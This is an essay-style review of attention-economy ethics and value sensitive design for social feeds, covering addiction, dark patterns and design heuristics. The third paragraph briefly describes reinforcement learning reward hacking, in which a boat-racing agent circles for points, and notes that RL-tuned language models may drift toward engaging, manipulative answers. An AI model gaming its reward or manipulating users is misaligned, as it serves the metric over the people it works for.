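As a remedy, Schuster and Lazar proposed a personal filter built on a large language model, at a time when GPT-4 was a leading model. Others had already suggested letting users choose an independent recommender to run on top of a platform. That idea had made little progress, partly because such a recommender would need records of behaviour that platforms don't share. A language model doesn't need these records because it can select posts based on their content and on users' answers to questions about what matters to them.

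Users could instruct the filter in ordinary language, for example to leave out anything infuriating unless it is really important. The filter could likewise explain that it showed a post about the culture war, a topic that usually makes the user angry, because the post concerns a coming referendum. Users could then accept or reject that reason, which they cannot do with a ranking score. Schuster and Lazar expect subscriptions to fund such filters, so their makers would have no motive to prolong scrolling.

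They also expect the filter to be less manipulative, because reinforcement learning would not drive it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and repeats whatever earns a reward. OpenAI once trained a system this way to play a boat-racing game, and the boat learned to go round in circles hitting targets for points without finishing the race. A recommender rewarded for engagement might similarly learn to change users' tastes into ones that are easier to satisfy. But Schuster and Lazar note that developers also use reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models, and that it can favour engaging answers. The filter would therefore reduce the danger of manipulation without removing it.

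Schuster and Lazar's own argument raises a harder problem. If relying on a good recommender weakens the skill of directing attention, relying on a good filter should weaken it too. They answer that users would keep thinking because the filter would give them reasons and discuss its choices. But a user who has found the explanations sensible for six months may well stop reading them, just as the drivers stopped watching the road even though they could have watched it at any time. Schuster and Lazar also leave open whether people would take the time to train such a filter. And since the filter would follow users' stated values, someone who values ridicule could ask for more of it.

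### Harm, insult and exploitation

Williams, Schuster and Lazar are mainly concerned with what users can still do, while Bhargava and Velasquez, in *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, examine how companies treat users. They focus on addiction, which they identify using the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six signs: the activity dominates someone's thoughts, alters their mood, requires increasing doses, causes distress when unavailable, creates conflict within themselves or with others, and draws them back after they try to stop. They argue that a company that addicts its users wrongs them in three ways.

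First, addicting users harms them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that a life with dignity requires, and Bhargava and Velasquez cite research linking social media or internet addiction with damage to seven of them, including health, clear thinking, friendship and play. Anticipating the objection that social media also does a great deal of good, they argue that these benefits do not excuse the addiction, because people could keep in touch, learn and organise just as well without unpredictable rewards, counts of likes and pages that never end.

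It is unclear how many people this affects. Surveys using different questionnaires found addiction in 8.6% of a sample of young Peruvians and in 36.9% of the social media users in a group of Indian students. Evidence of cause and effect is also patchy. Some studies found that heavily dependent users became more depressed over the next six to nine months, but these studies were observational, so the dependence may not have been the cause. In a randomized experiment, Facebook users who gave it up for a week had fewer symptoms of depression. That experiment tested ordinary use, though, and as Bhargava and Velasquez note, spending a lot of time on a platform is not the same as being addicted to it.

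The second wrong is an insult to users. A feed learns from what each user does and gets better at holding that user's attention, whereas a cigarette does not adapt to the person who smokes it. The company thus recruits people into making the product more addictive for themselves. Bhargava and Velasquez consider this worse than paternalism, because a paternalist at least considers what would be good for you, while this treatment expresses the idea that your interests do not count at all.

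The third is exploitation, which the philosopher Allen Wood defines as using someone's weakness for one's own ends. Bhargava and Velasquez hold that exploitation is wrong when it also shows disrespect. They point out that a recovering gambler can stay out of casinos, but someone recovering from social media addiction still needs a phone and the internet for work, study and medical results, and using either can bring the craving back.

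The argument about insult is the most original of the three and the easiest to challenge. A feed that learns from its users' behaviour may also help them find a good plumber or a lost friend, and nobody would call that demeaning. So the insult must lie in the company's disregard for what its product does to people. Bhargava and Velasquez say they take no position on whether companies intend harm, but they need to show that companies don't care about it. The well-meaning company in Kleinberg and colleagues' model harms people by misreading their clicks, but it doesn't insult them unless it carries on after someone points out the mistake.

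Bhargava and Velasquez stay close to the language of rights and call Nussbaum's capabilities entitlements. They add a standard for the company's attitude, which a regulator who only measures harm would miss. However, they still describe the user mainly as someone to whom things happen.

### Seeing other people

In 2015 a dentist from Minnesota killed a well-known lion, Cecil, on a hunting trip in Zimbabwe. Within a day Twitter users had posted 670,000 messages with the lion's hashtag. Protesters gathered outside the dental practice, and people who had never been there gave it bad reviews. Williams treats the episode as a loss of "daylight", in which outrage replaced thinking about justice. Marin (2024), in *Attending to the Online Other*, asks instead how people's perception of the dentist had changed.

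Lavinia Marin, a philosopher of technology, argues that nobody can be a moral agent alone. I may decide things for myself, but if everyone dismisses my decisions or never notices them, I have little agency in practice. Others have to recognise me as someone who makes decisions and answers for the results. To do so, they need to notice that my body can suffer as theirs can, and to see me as an individual rather than an example of a type. Social media makes both difficult, so Marin concludes that it hinders people from recognising one another as moral agents.

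She draws on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch for the part about individuals. Murdoch thought that most of the moral work is done before anyone makes a choice, and wrote that "I can only choose in the world that I can see". In her best-known example, a woman dislikes her son's wife. Suspecting that she may be prejudiced, the woman makes herself look again, and gradually comes to see her daughter-in-law differently. Her behaviour may not change, and nobody else need know, but in Murdoch's view she has done something morally important.

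Marin thinks platforms get in the way of that second look. In ordinary life, what stands out about a person keeps changing as we pay attention to them, but online one feature can stick. The dentist apologised, but most people still saw him as the man who shot the lion, because strangers knew nothing else about him and kept reminding one another of it. In 2023 a young woman posted her picture beside one of David Hume to joke about what philosophers look like now. She had done nothing wrong, but men who fixated on her looks and her sex sent her threats.

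Marin also argues that people on a platform have to signal attention deliberately, by clicking buttons. If you read every update a friend posts on Facebook and worry about her but never click on anything, she has no idea that you care, whereas in person she would see it in your face. Since people cannot respond to everything, ignoring others becomes the normal way to treat them.

This argument rests on examples, and targets of worldwide outrage are not typical users. Villages have also held people to one reputation for life, without any software. Marin herself says that the crowd exaggerated the dentist's agency by reducing him to one act that no apology could make up for, so they did not overlook it. He lost the chance for others to revise their view of him, and her argument is stronger if it rests on that loss.

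Murdoch's example also counts against the weight Marin gives to bodies and faces. As Marin acknowledges, the mother-in-law could do all her rethinking in her head, by going over old impressions. She needs material to reconsider more than she needs her daughter-in-law to be present. A friend's long essay provides plenty of material, possibly more than a chat in a corridor would. If a feed shows an angry argument instead of the essay, the obstacle is the ranking, which a company could change without letting users see each other's faces.

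### Attention as practice

Marin was also one of nine philosophers, led by Gunter Bombaerts, who argued in 2023 that most opponents of the attention economy still treat attention as a resource, an objection the manifesto later repeated. They called such opposition the libertarian critique and said that someone who asks only for control has no account of what attention is good for. They proposed treating attention as a practice, something people do with effort, get better at and learn from one another.

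They took the idea from Buddhism. Western courses in mindfulness often teach people to observe their thoughts without judging them. In early Buddhist teaching, however, mindfulness is only one part of an "eightfold path" that also covers how people understand the world, speak, act and earn a living. Three parts of the path concern attention directly:

- *Right concentration* interrupts the chain of cravings.
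- *Right effort* means judging whether one's present state of mind is wholesome, and changing it if not.
- *Right mindfulness* means taking in the whole situation while remembering what the practice is for.

A person on their fortieth video would stop, ask whether watching was doing any good, and recall what they care about. Each of these steps requires some idea of what a good life is.

Bombaerts and colleagues built their manifesto, which has some fifty signatories, on this foundation. They argue that all attention is "embedded", meaning that people's values and beliefs guide what they notice, and what they notice gradually shapes their values and beliefs. In their view, the attention economy has its own moral ideal, which they call the free flow of easy gratification. Under this ideal, effort and waiting are pointless because everything good is a click away. Those who defend users' rights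 complain that the companies fail to live up to this ideal, but they don't challenge the ideal itself. The signatories conclude that critics have to offer a different one, and they choose the relief of suffering.

One account distinguishes *attention* from *attending*. The noun suggests a stock that someone can own or sell, while the verb also means caring for someone, as a nurse attends a patient. An "ecology of attending" would be a socio-technical system whose members and machines support that kind of care. It would aim to relieve avoidable suffering rather than gratify each person separately.

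The work of the French philosopher Simone Weil offers a way to reach a similar view without Buddhism. In the manifesto's summary, attention for Weil means assenting to a reality that one recognises as beyond one's control. A feed ranked by predicted response gives little practice in this, because it selects what viewers see according to how they are likely to react.

### Is the criticism of liberals fair?

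"Libertarian" was an odd name for critics who often want more regulation, and the published manifesto uses "liberal" instead. But it uses one European Parliament resolution to represent the whole outlook. A draft, *From an attention economy to an ecology of attending. A manifesto* (Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues, 2024), likened such efforts to greenwashing and called them "attention-washing". The published version drops that charge and opens by endorsing what policymakers are doing.

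Liberal philosophy also deals with values more than the manifesto acknowledges. The liberal philosopher John Rawls held that citizens have a sense of justice and a capacity to form and revise an idea of the good, which is close to a definition of a moral subject. A liberal can therefore object to a feed that weakens this capacity, as Williams does, without choosing anyone's ideals for them. The 2023 paper itself says that Williams goes beyond the libertarian critique. The criticism does apply to campaigners and lawmakers who speak only of giving users back control.

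The manifesto openly states its idea of the good life. Its signatories can also point out that a company that ranks posts by engagement promotes an ideal without saying so. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks leaving feeds as they are is neutral, but it does not show that relieving suffering should replace engagement as the ideal. Someone could agree that values guide all attention and still prefer to commit to truth, beauty, God or excellence at chess.

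People who reject Buddhist premises can still accept much of this. The claim that attention is embedded doesn't depend on believing in awakening or the absence of a self, and Murdoch, Weil, Schuster and Lazar all argue for something like it on other grounds. The signatories say that many other approaches could support their project, and cite Christian and Sufi work. Nearly everyone also agrees that less suffering is better. The contrast with gratification is harder to accept, because many people see nothing wrong with an hour of silly videos after work and will reject a view that treats it as a moral failing.

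### What would a designer change?

The manifesto ends with three questions about technology, addressed to designers among others:

1. How can it help people acknowledge that they live in relation to others and are not self-sufficient?
2. How can it make them aware that they are always committed to some moral framework, even an unspoken one?
3. Which technologies do people want, and how can these strengthen the motivation to attend to suffering?

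Bombaerts and colleagues admit that "we do not really know" the answers, and that the consequences for design are hard to state. We can work out some of these consequences from the two invented posts, the angry argument and the friend's essay. To answer the question about relationships, a designer would have to find out what happens to the friend, for example whether people who know her ever see what she writes. To make the moral framework visible, the designer could add a plain notice that the app put the argument first because people tend to reply to it. A user who reads that notice every day might start to wonder whether replying is worth it.

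Relieving suffering is much harder to build in. If the feed ranked posts by how badly the people who wrote them needed help, its users would soon be exhausted. Marin mentions Prince Myshkin in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, who charms everyone he meets by giving them his full attention, then disappoints them all because he cannot sustain it. The manifesto complicates the question by suggesting that technology might first help people attend to the autonomy, authenticity and contentment that the attention economy promises but fails to deliver. Most liberals would rank these goods highly, so a designer who began with them could do much of the design work without settling the dispute over ideals.

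The accounts also conflict over effort. Schuster and Lazar would give people a filter that reads thousands of posts for them. According to the 2023 paper, a technology that relieves users of the effort of attending will fail by design, and mindfulness apps alone are unlikely to be enough. A designer could try to satisfy both accounts, perhaps by letting the filter remove junk and leaving the user to choose among what remains. The designer would still have to decide what counts as junk, how many posts to leave, and how to tell whether anyone is attending better as a result.

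## How does value sensitive design turn a value into a design requirement?

To make a feed serve friendship, someone has to decide what the software should do differently and be able to defend that decision to the people it affects. Value sensitive design (VSD) is the best-known method for doing this. It developed alongside a simpler approach that relied on the designer's conscience.

In 1999 Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander published eight principles for persuasive technology, which is technology designed to change what people think or do. They said its creators should take responsibility for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted, and should never misinform people to persuade them. Their "golden rule" is that creators should never try to persuade anyone of something they themselves would not consent to be persuaded of.

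Under this rule, an executive who builds an app but avoids it at home has acted wrongly. But an engineer who enjoys spending the evening on angry arguments can approve autoplay for everyone without breaking the rule, because it doesn't require designers to consult anyone else. In 2009 the computer scientist Janet Davis proposed that designers of persuasive systems use VSD and participatory design, in which future users help design the product. Both methods require designers to find out what other people value.

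### Three kinds of investigation

In a 2006 chapter, Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning counted friendship, clean air and morning tea among the things people value. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, the fullest account of the method, keep this broad sense of the word but put the emphasis on ethics and morality. Designers then investigate a technology in three ways:

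- In a *conceptual* investigation, they work out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. When Friedman and colleagues studied trust online, they decided that people trust when others could harm them and they believe those others won't. Many engineers use "trust" for a machine that works reliably, which is a different thing to design for.
- In an *empirical* investigation, they use interviews, surveys, observation or experiments to learn how people understand these values, which ones they put first, and whether they act as they say.
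- In a *technical* investigation, they examine how a system's features help or hinder a value, or design new features to support it. For example, a blurred video link between offices shows that a colleague is in, while a sharp one also shows what the colleague is doing.

A team can begin with the conceptual, empirical or technical investigation and is supposed to go back and forth between them. The first thorough use of the method concerned browser cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The researchers analysed what informed consent would require online, examined how existing browsers handled it, designed and tested improvements, and then revised their analysis based on the results.

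Suppose a team applied value sensitive design to the two invented posts, the angry argument and the friend's long essay. In its conceptual work, the team might ask whether friendship requires people to read what their friends write, or only to know how their friends are doing. Interviews might reveal that the friend minds silence more than a small audience. The technical work would include finding out how much the ranking score favours replies over likes.

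The team can also redesign the rules and habits around the software. Friedman and Hendry describe CodeCOOP, a system that engineers at a large software company used to share code and answer one another's questions. Such systems often fail because a few people do the work and many others benefit. The researchers therefore surveyed engineers about both possible features, such as anonymous posts, and management policies, such as counting contributions in performance reviews. The Tavistock researchers had likewise considered technology and work organisation together in their study of coal mines. The unit for which CodeCOOP was built adopted it, and management then released it across an organisation of more than 30,000 engineers.

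### Who has a stake

VSD distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. For instance, doctors and nurses use a medical record system, but the patients whose records it holds may never see it. Friedman and Hendry define stakeholders by role, so one person can be both. A police officer who operates a patrol car's camera during a shift may become an indirect stakeholder that evening by walking past a colleague's camera.

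The friend who wrote the essay is a direct stakeholder because she posts on the platform. The man ridiculed in the angry argument is an indirect stakeholder because the platform affects him, though he may never have had an account. Engagement data includes clicks from the people who ridicule him but nothing from him, so a team that studied only users would miss him.

Designers can notice such people before release by writing *value scenarios*, short stories that imagine a technology after many people have used it for a long time. A scenario about hiding the number of likes might follow a teenager who stops comparing her photographs with her classmates'. It might also include a small charity that can no longer show a sponsor how popular its posts are, and users who start counting comments instead. The scenario gives the team specific possibilities to ask about in interviews.

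The list of stakeholders can grow without limit, because a popular platform affects almost everyone a little. Friedman and Hendry admit that they have no guaranteed way to complete the list. They also have no principled rule for when an indirect stakeholder's interests should outweigh a user's. (Whether any of these people get a say in what a company optimises is a further question, about power.)

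### When values pull against each other

Designing for one value often interferes with another. Friedman and Hendry recount how a newspaper installed a computer system that let editors open reporters' unfinished drafts without asking. Editors wanted to know how stories were progressing, while reporters wanted privacy until their drafts were ready. Once the reporters found out, some hid their drafts in files with obscure names.

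Friedman and Hendry prefer to call a conflict between values a "value tension" because "trade-off" suggests that one side has to lose. For example, a system could have shown editors a story's topic and expected finishing date without showing them the draft. They also advise looking for actions that people can support for different reasons. One household may want a dishwasher that runs at off-peak times to save money, another to save energy, and the designer can satisfy both without deciding which reason is better. If nothing works, a team can pause the project.

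The *value dams and flows* technique, which came out of the CodeCOOP work, helps narrow a list of options. The team first discards any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to (the dams). It then favours the remaining options that many people find appealing (the flows). The figures below are invented and use thresholds of 10% strong objection for a dam and 50% appeal for a flow.

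| Option for a feed | Strongly object | Find it appealing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell authors which friends read their long posts | 18% | 62% | Discard |
| Hide the number of likes | 4% | 55% | Favour |
| Stop the feed for a minute after 50 posts | 25% | 40% | Discard |
| Send a weekly digest of friends' long posts | 2% | 35% | Keep as a possibility |

Read receipts would have won a simple popularity vote. The dam protects the 18% who strongly object, perhaps because they don't want to explain to a friend why they read a message and didn't reply. But the designers choose the thresholds, and if they raised the dam to 20%, read receipts would stay in and rank first. The technique also treats all strong objections alike, whether someone fears harassment or fears losing an audience.

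### The value hierarchy

Dams and flows help a team choose among features but don't explain how a feature serves a value. For that, many designers use the value hierarchy, which the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel set out in 2013. It has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. One of his examples was housing for laying hens. The value is animal welfare, one norm is that hens should have enough living space, and the requirement is a minimum area per hen. (EU law sets this at 750 square centimetres for hens in the larger, "enriched" cages.)

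Two relations connect the levels. Going down, a norm *specifies* a value by stating what the value requires in a particular setting. Going up, a requirement is *for the sake of* a norm, and the norm is for the sake of the value. The requirement to give each hen 750 square centimetres would therefore lose its justification if someone showed that hens with that much room were still miserable.

A hierarchy for the friend's essay might look like this:

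- **Value:** friendship.
- **Norm:** people should have a fair chance of seeing what their close friends write.
- **Requirement:** if a close friend has posted in the past two days, one of the first ten items in the feed is that friend's post.

Each step down involves a judgement that someone could dispute. Another designer might specify friendship as being able to tell when a friend needs help, which would lead to quite different features. *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, which proposes a revised version of the method, quotes van de Poel's remark that the process "is hardly deductive", since a designer can specify a value in more than one way. The hierarchy records the reasoning so that others can see where they disagree.

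A designer who reasons from the requirement up to the value is making a factual claim that a test could refute. For example, users might scroll past a friend's post as fast as they would past an advertisement, in which case the feed would meet its requirement without helping the friendship.

### From authenticity to a like button

In *Translating the value of well-being into design features of social media platforms*, Figueroa, Marin and colleagues (2026) used the hierarchy to redesign social media for young people's mental well-being. They began with a published review that divides mental well-being into 24 "conceptions", such as autonomy, connectedness and happiness. Between September 2023 and February 2024, they interviewed six experts in fields such as youth mental health and the ethics of technology, and held a focus group in Delft with six regular social media users.

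The researchers inferred participants' values from norms, the things participants wanted a platform to do or stop doing, rather than asking them to name their values, because people rarely talk in such terms. To make the discussion concrete, they showed the focus group some material from Dime, a new platform advertised as good for well-being. They then labelled 1,820 passages in the transcripts, counted how often each theme came up, and noted which themes came up together.

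Authenticity was one of the commonest. One participant had favourite pictures on their phone that they would never post because the pictures weren't "Instagram worthy". An expert worried that influencers present such clear identities that young people become confused about their own. Figueroa and colleagues specified the value through two norms, that a platform should promote sincere expression and that it should encourage people to share genuine content. They derived these possible requirements:

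- Remove visible counts of likes and comments.
- Remove filters that improve people's appearance.
- As an alternative to banning edited pictures, have users share a picture on the spot, as the app BeReal does by giving them two minutes to take it.

The reasoning that leads from the unposted photograph to a design without a like count is easy to follow. It also shows why the researchers think authenticity and connection depend on each other. People post polished pictures to get likes, which feel like connection, but the audience that likes the pictures sees little of what they are really like.

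The participants raised doubts about the last step. They said that whether likes were bad depended on why someone posted and how much weight they gave the numbers. Removing the like count from a graduation photograph might take away a simple pleasure, and people who want approval could still look for it in the comments. The group also thought that a compulsory reminder after, say, five minutes of scrolling would annoy people, and preferred reminders that users could choose and word themselves.

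Nobody built or tested any of these features, so the study supports the upper part of the hierarchy better than the lower. Even the evidence for the upper part comes from very few people. The six members of the focus group, which Figueroa and colleagues call adolescent, were aged 18 to 25, with an average age of 24, and four were university students. Their wishes are weak evidence of what 14-year-olds want, the group that governments are now banning from social media. The researchers acknowledge these limits and call for larger studies and for tests of whether design changes improve well-being.

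Counting mentions is also a doubtful way to rank values. Connection was mentioned most, but perhaps because the group had just looked at an app for keeping up with friends. The experts talked more about reflection, by which they meant examining how a platform affects one's thoughts and behaviour. This is close to what Williams calls daylight. The young participants mostly expressed this theme as a wish for screen-time limits, so a designer who listened only to them might have built a timer and done nothing more to support reflection.

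### The same value on both sides of a platform

Researchers specified the values in the Delft hierarchy, but on a working platform engineers and managers do this, and their choices affect users. In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) compared how practitioners and users viewed the recommender system on a large Chinese platform for local services such as restaurant meals. After a literature review and two focus groups, they interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners in April and May 2021. The practitioners, all from one company, were six algorithm engineers, two product managers and two software architects. The users were aged 20 to 40.

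Both groups cared about the same five values, but they usually meant different things by them.

| Value | What practitioners did | What users said |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation quality | Put accuracy first and measured it by clicks and purchases | Wanted more that was new, and judged accuracy by things like the time it took to find a good item |
| Privacy | Collected data with permission and removed identifying details | Worried about what the system inferred and about companies sharing data |
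| Transparency | Attached short reasons to items, such as "delicious and hygienic" | Often overlooked the reasons or found them empty, and wanted an explanation mainly when something went wrong |
| Fairness | Tried to give less popular items more exposure | Worried about paying more than other customers and about shops buying their way up the list |
| Trustworthiness | Checked merchants and filtered out fake reviews | Lost trust after a few bad items or suspicious ratings |

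Fairness is the clearest example. Practitioners thought about the health of the whole platform, where a few popular shops could take nearly all the recommendations and drive the rest away, while users thought about the prices they paid. Some users believed that the platform raised prices for regular customers, and one suspected that iPhone owners paid more. In terms of the value hierarchy, the two groups agreed on the value but disagreed on the norm. An engineer could therefore make recommendations fairer to shops without users noticing. Users could even come to see the platform as less fair, since an obscure shop in the list looks as if it has paid to be there.

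Chen and colleagues trace the tensions to several sources. Practitioners relied on averages, while users remembered the worst case. One user said that a certain food would make her feel too sick to eat anything, yet the usual measures count a recommendation of it as just one more miss. Practitioners worked on transparency in general, but users wanted it at particular moments. The tension over privacy came partly from an imbalance of power, because users had little control over how the company used their data or what it inferred. Users also brought suspicions from other platforms, so they could distrust a company that behaved well because of what its competitors had done.

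Interviews can establish that users suspect price discrimination, but not whether it occurs, and the right remedy depends on whether it does. Chen and colleagues recommend, among other things, explaining practitioners' efforts to the public in plainer language, which would help if the suspicions are mistaken. But if regular customers do pay more, the company should change its prices. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the study also left out merchants, who have a stake in how the platform ranks them.

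Someone ordering lunch also wants different things from someone scrolling a social feed, so these results may not carry over. Users said they could tolerate an opaque system because little was at stake. Chen and colleagues originally considered autonomy and controllability too, but dropped both because interviewees said little about them. Dropping them is reasonable in a study of what people on this platform care about, but risky as a general procedure, because people used to a feed that decides for them may be the least likely to mention autonomy.

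### Can the method tell a value from a preference?

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that VSD has no way to separate "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (Jacobs and Huldtgren, 2018) develops this objection, arguing that empirical work can show that people hold a value but not that they ought to hold it. A team that infers the second from the first commits what philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy. If most users of a feed sincerely value ridiculing strangers, a survey can show this just as accurately as it could show that they value friendship.

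Jacobs and Huldtgren want designers to adopt an ethical theory and name it explicitly. They reject very general theories, because an instruction such as "maximise utility" rarely settles a particular design question. They also reject reasoning from case to case without principles, because someone still has to say what makes two cases alike. They favour a "mid-level" theory, a small set of principles for one field that designers can make more specific. The best-known example is Beauchamp and Childress's four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Such a theory should explain and justify moral claims, and be simple enough for a design team to use without a philosopher.

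Their main argument for the middle level is that people who disagree about the foundations of ethics often agree on mid-level principles. A Kantian and a utilitarian can both accept respect for autonomy in medical research. The argument is plausible in that case, but attention is a harder one. Bombaerts and colleagues want technology to help people attend to suffering, while many liberals want it to leave people free to choose what they attend to. These principles conflict even though both are already mid-level.

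Principles alone would not settle the case of ridicule either. Respect for autonomy favours letting users see what they enjoy, while avoiding harm favours protecting the person they laugh at, and Jacobs and Huldtgren concede that people weigh such principles differently. Still, principles improve on counting preferences because they would require the team to consider the victim's interests even if no survey had reached him, and to explain how it weighed them.

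Friedman and Hendry reply that they deliberately left the choice of moral theory open. Moral philosophers have not agreed on one, and designers have already combined VSD with care ethics and just war theory. They add that VSD still has moral content, because the duty to consider indirect stakeholders gives moral standing to people a company might ignore. The philosopher Steven Umbrello goes further and argues that VSD is already committed to human well-being, justice and dignity. These commitments rule out some designs, but they are so broad that most companies could endorse them without changing their feeds.

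Researchers at Delft answer the objection in their own version of the method. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* says that designers should aim for moral acceptability as well as social acceptance, and so should scrutinise stakeholders' values. This accepts Manders-Huits's point but leaves open what standard designers should judge those values by. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* describes one attempt to supply a standard, based on the capability approach, the family of theories that includes Nussbaum's list. However, *Ethics and Values in Design*, a critical review of the field, observes that Jacobs and Huldtgren leave the choice of theory to the designer. A design team with that freedom can choose a theory because it is convenient.

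IEEE 7000, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in 2021, sets out a more structured process related to VSD. A team describes a system and its context, identifies and ranks the values at stake, turns them into "ethical value requirements", and derives system requirements from those with the help of risk assessment. To identify values, the team considers the system from the standpoints of utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, although Jacobs and Huldtgren would probably find these theories too general to settle conflicts. Because the standard governs the process, a company can follow it correctly and still rank the values badly.

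### Whose values count as universal?

Friedman and Hendry have also faced the opposite complaint, that VSD assumes too much about what everyone values. Friedman and colleagues had argued that people everywhere hold certain values, though cultures express them differently. They had also published a list of values that often matter in computer systems, including privacy, autonomy and trust. In 2012 Alan Borning, who had helped to found the method, and Michael Muller argued that VSD need not decide whether any values are universal. They also criticised researchers for writing impersonally, which made their own assumptions look like impartial findings, and urged them to say who they were and what they valued.

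Someone who starts with a list written mostly by American academics will look for privacy and autonomy, and may overlook values that people elsewhere would mention first. Friedman and Hendry accept that any list is incomplete and can favour the groups who recognise themselves in it. They keep theirs as a starting point because a team without one would have to start from nothing each time, and because naming a value helps secure time and money for it within a project. A teaching guide from Northeastern University is less cautious. It tells designers that accessibility, justice, human rights and privacy are universal and that they can safely assume these are always at stake.

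Borning and Muller's advice conflicts less with the demand for ethical theory than it might seem to. A team can openly reject ridicule as entertainment, give its reasons, and admit that those reasons are its own. Jacobs and Huldtgren present an explicit theory partly as a way to answer Borning and Muller's complaint about hidden voices.

### When values change after release

A value hierarchy describes what people valued at the time it was made. Figueroa and colleagues note that they interviewed people when worry about social media was high, and that they would have heard different things in its early days. In "Design for value change" (2018), van de Poel argued that the VSD literature had paid too little attention to such shifts. New values can emerge, existing ones can gain or lose importance, and people can start to understand a value differently or draw new norms from it.

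Van de Poel suggested three properties that help a system cope with changing values. An adaptable system can be altered by its designers after release. A flexible system can be used in new ways without a redesign. A robust system continues to serve people acceptably when their values change, without any alteration. Umbrello and van de Poel later recommended monitoring AI systems for as long as they are in use, because systems that learn can have effects nobody foresaw during design.

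Feeds are already adaptable, since a company can change a weight in the ranking score in an afternoon. It is harder to know which changes in people's values to follow. Suppose a platform surveys its users every year and finds that they care less and less about what their friends write. They may have found better ways to keep up with friends, in which case the designers should update the hierarchy. Or the feed may have shown them so little of their friends that they stopped missing them. The survey results would look the same in both cases, so a team that relied on them alone could mistake harm caused by the feed for a new design requirement.

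## Can an interface be designed to respect attention?

A company can change how people use its app without changing its ranking score, by changing what they see and touch. Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and pull-to-refresh are examples. Monge Roffarello, Lukoff and De Russis (2023) catalogue these and other designs in *Defining and Identifying Attention Capture Deceptive Designs in Digital Interfaces*. To compile the catalogue, they searched a large database of computing research for papers published between 2000 and June 2022. Their search terms included "attention economy" and "dark pattern", a common name for an interface that manipulates people against their own interests.

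The search returned 1,334 records. Many were duplicates, and others dealt only with privacy, users' habits or remedies such as timers, rather than the designs themselves. Monge Roffarello and colleagues drew a definition and eleven patterns from the remaining 43 papers.

They define an attention-capture pattern as one that designers use to exploit psychological weaknesses, and that often leads people to forget what they came for, lose their sense of time and control, and later feel regret. Some patterns exploit a known bias, such as the preference for immediate rewards. Others automate the experience so the user never has to decide anything. The harm has to concern attention, so the catalogue leaves out the countdown clocks on shopping sites, which mainly cost people money.

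Besides infinite scroll, autoplay and pull-to-refresh, it contains these eight patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty-pleasure recommendations | Personal suggestions appeal to a user's particular weaknesses | A YouTube homepage full of viral videos |
| Disguised ads and recommendations | Paid or suggested items look like friends' posts, so people open them by mistake | An Instagram advertisement between friends' stories, with a tiny label |
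| Recapture notifications | A trivial message gives someone who has left a reason to come back | An alert about what other people have been doing |
| Playing by appointment | The service sets the time, and people who miss it lose something | Snapchat streaks, which end if two friends skip a day |
| Grinding | People repeat a dull task to earn a reward | Killing monsters for points in an online game |
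| Attentional roach motel | Joining is easy and leaving is hard | The six steps needed to close a Facebook account |
| Time fog | The screen hides signs of how long someone has been there | A Netflix player that didn't show the time elapsed |
| Fake social notifications | The software sends a message that seems to come from a person | A game that reports things a player's friends never did |

Monge Roffarello and colleagues classify four of the eleven designs as deceptive: disguised ads, the roach motel, time fog and fake notifications. The other seven tempt people who may know what is happening. A company can often fix a deceptive design by being honest, for instance by putting a bigger label on an advertisement. Honesty helps less with infinite scroll, because most people already know the feed has no end.

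The evidence behind the patterns is uneven. Infinite scroll appears in 16 of the 43 papers and time fog in only one. These counts reflect what computing researchers write about, so they are a poor guide to how common or harmful a pattern is. The definition also depends partly on a pattern's effects, which vary from person to person. Autoplay suits someone playing music while they work but can keep another person up until two in the morning.

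*A Necessary Evil* (2026), a paper on teenagers and social media settings, describes another inventory, which covers 63 designs and 583 instances and sorts the designs by whether they pressure, entice, trap or lull people. The paper adds that researchers have found it easier to show how platforms design for attention than to show that their users are addicted. A designer can use either inventory without settling whether users are addicted.

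### Eight heuristics for a better screen

A list of bad designs doesn't tell anyone what to build. In 2025 the same three researchers published eight heuristics, or rules of thumb, for interfaces that respect attention. They based these on a second literature review, which began with 2,233 papers and ended with 55. Politecnico di Torino's *The Digital Attention Heuristics* groups the eight by three needs from self-determination theory, a psychological theory of what people require to be motivated and well:

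- **Autonomy**, or acting by one's own choice. An interface should support people's sense of agency, give them the information to decide whether to start or continue, balance purposeful use with open-ended use, and let them customise it.
- **Competence**, or being able to do things well. It should make starting and stopping as easy or as hard as suits the person and the situation, and teach good habits.
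- **Relatedness**, or connection with others. It should support meaningful and fair connections, and help people do things together away from the screen.

Suppose someone opens a video app to learn how to mend a bicycle tyre. Today they might land on a page of tempting videos about other things. The designer could balance purposeful and open-ended use by opening the app on a search box and hiding the recommendations behind a button. The viewer could queue three videos for the session, and the app would stop after the third. When the same person just wanted to unwind, one tap would bring the recommendations back.

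The app could also apply the heuristic about information. If the three videos last 8, 6 and 10 minutes, it could show before the first one starts that the list will take 24 minutes and end at 9:54, and it could keep the clock visible while they play. The publishing site Medium already does something similar by showing an estimated reading time on its articles.

In the Delft value hierarchy, the heuristics are roughly norms, and the 18 strategies that accompany them are closer to requirements. They come with a web tool that guides an evaluator through checks on an interface, such as whether it has natural stopping points. A related plug-in for design software scans a prototype, gives it a wellbeing score and suggests replacing infinite scroll with pages. A good score would show that a team had followed the recommendations, but only a trial can show whether people attend any better as a result.

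The research behind the heuristics is also uneven. According to Politecnico di Torino, 26 of the 55 papers informed the heuristic about agency and 23 informed the one about balancing kinds of use, while the two on relatedness draw on fewer papers. A designer who wants to help people control their own time therefore has much more research to use than one who worries that nobody will see a friend's essay.

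### What gives people a sense of control

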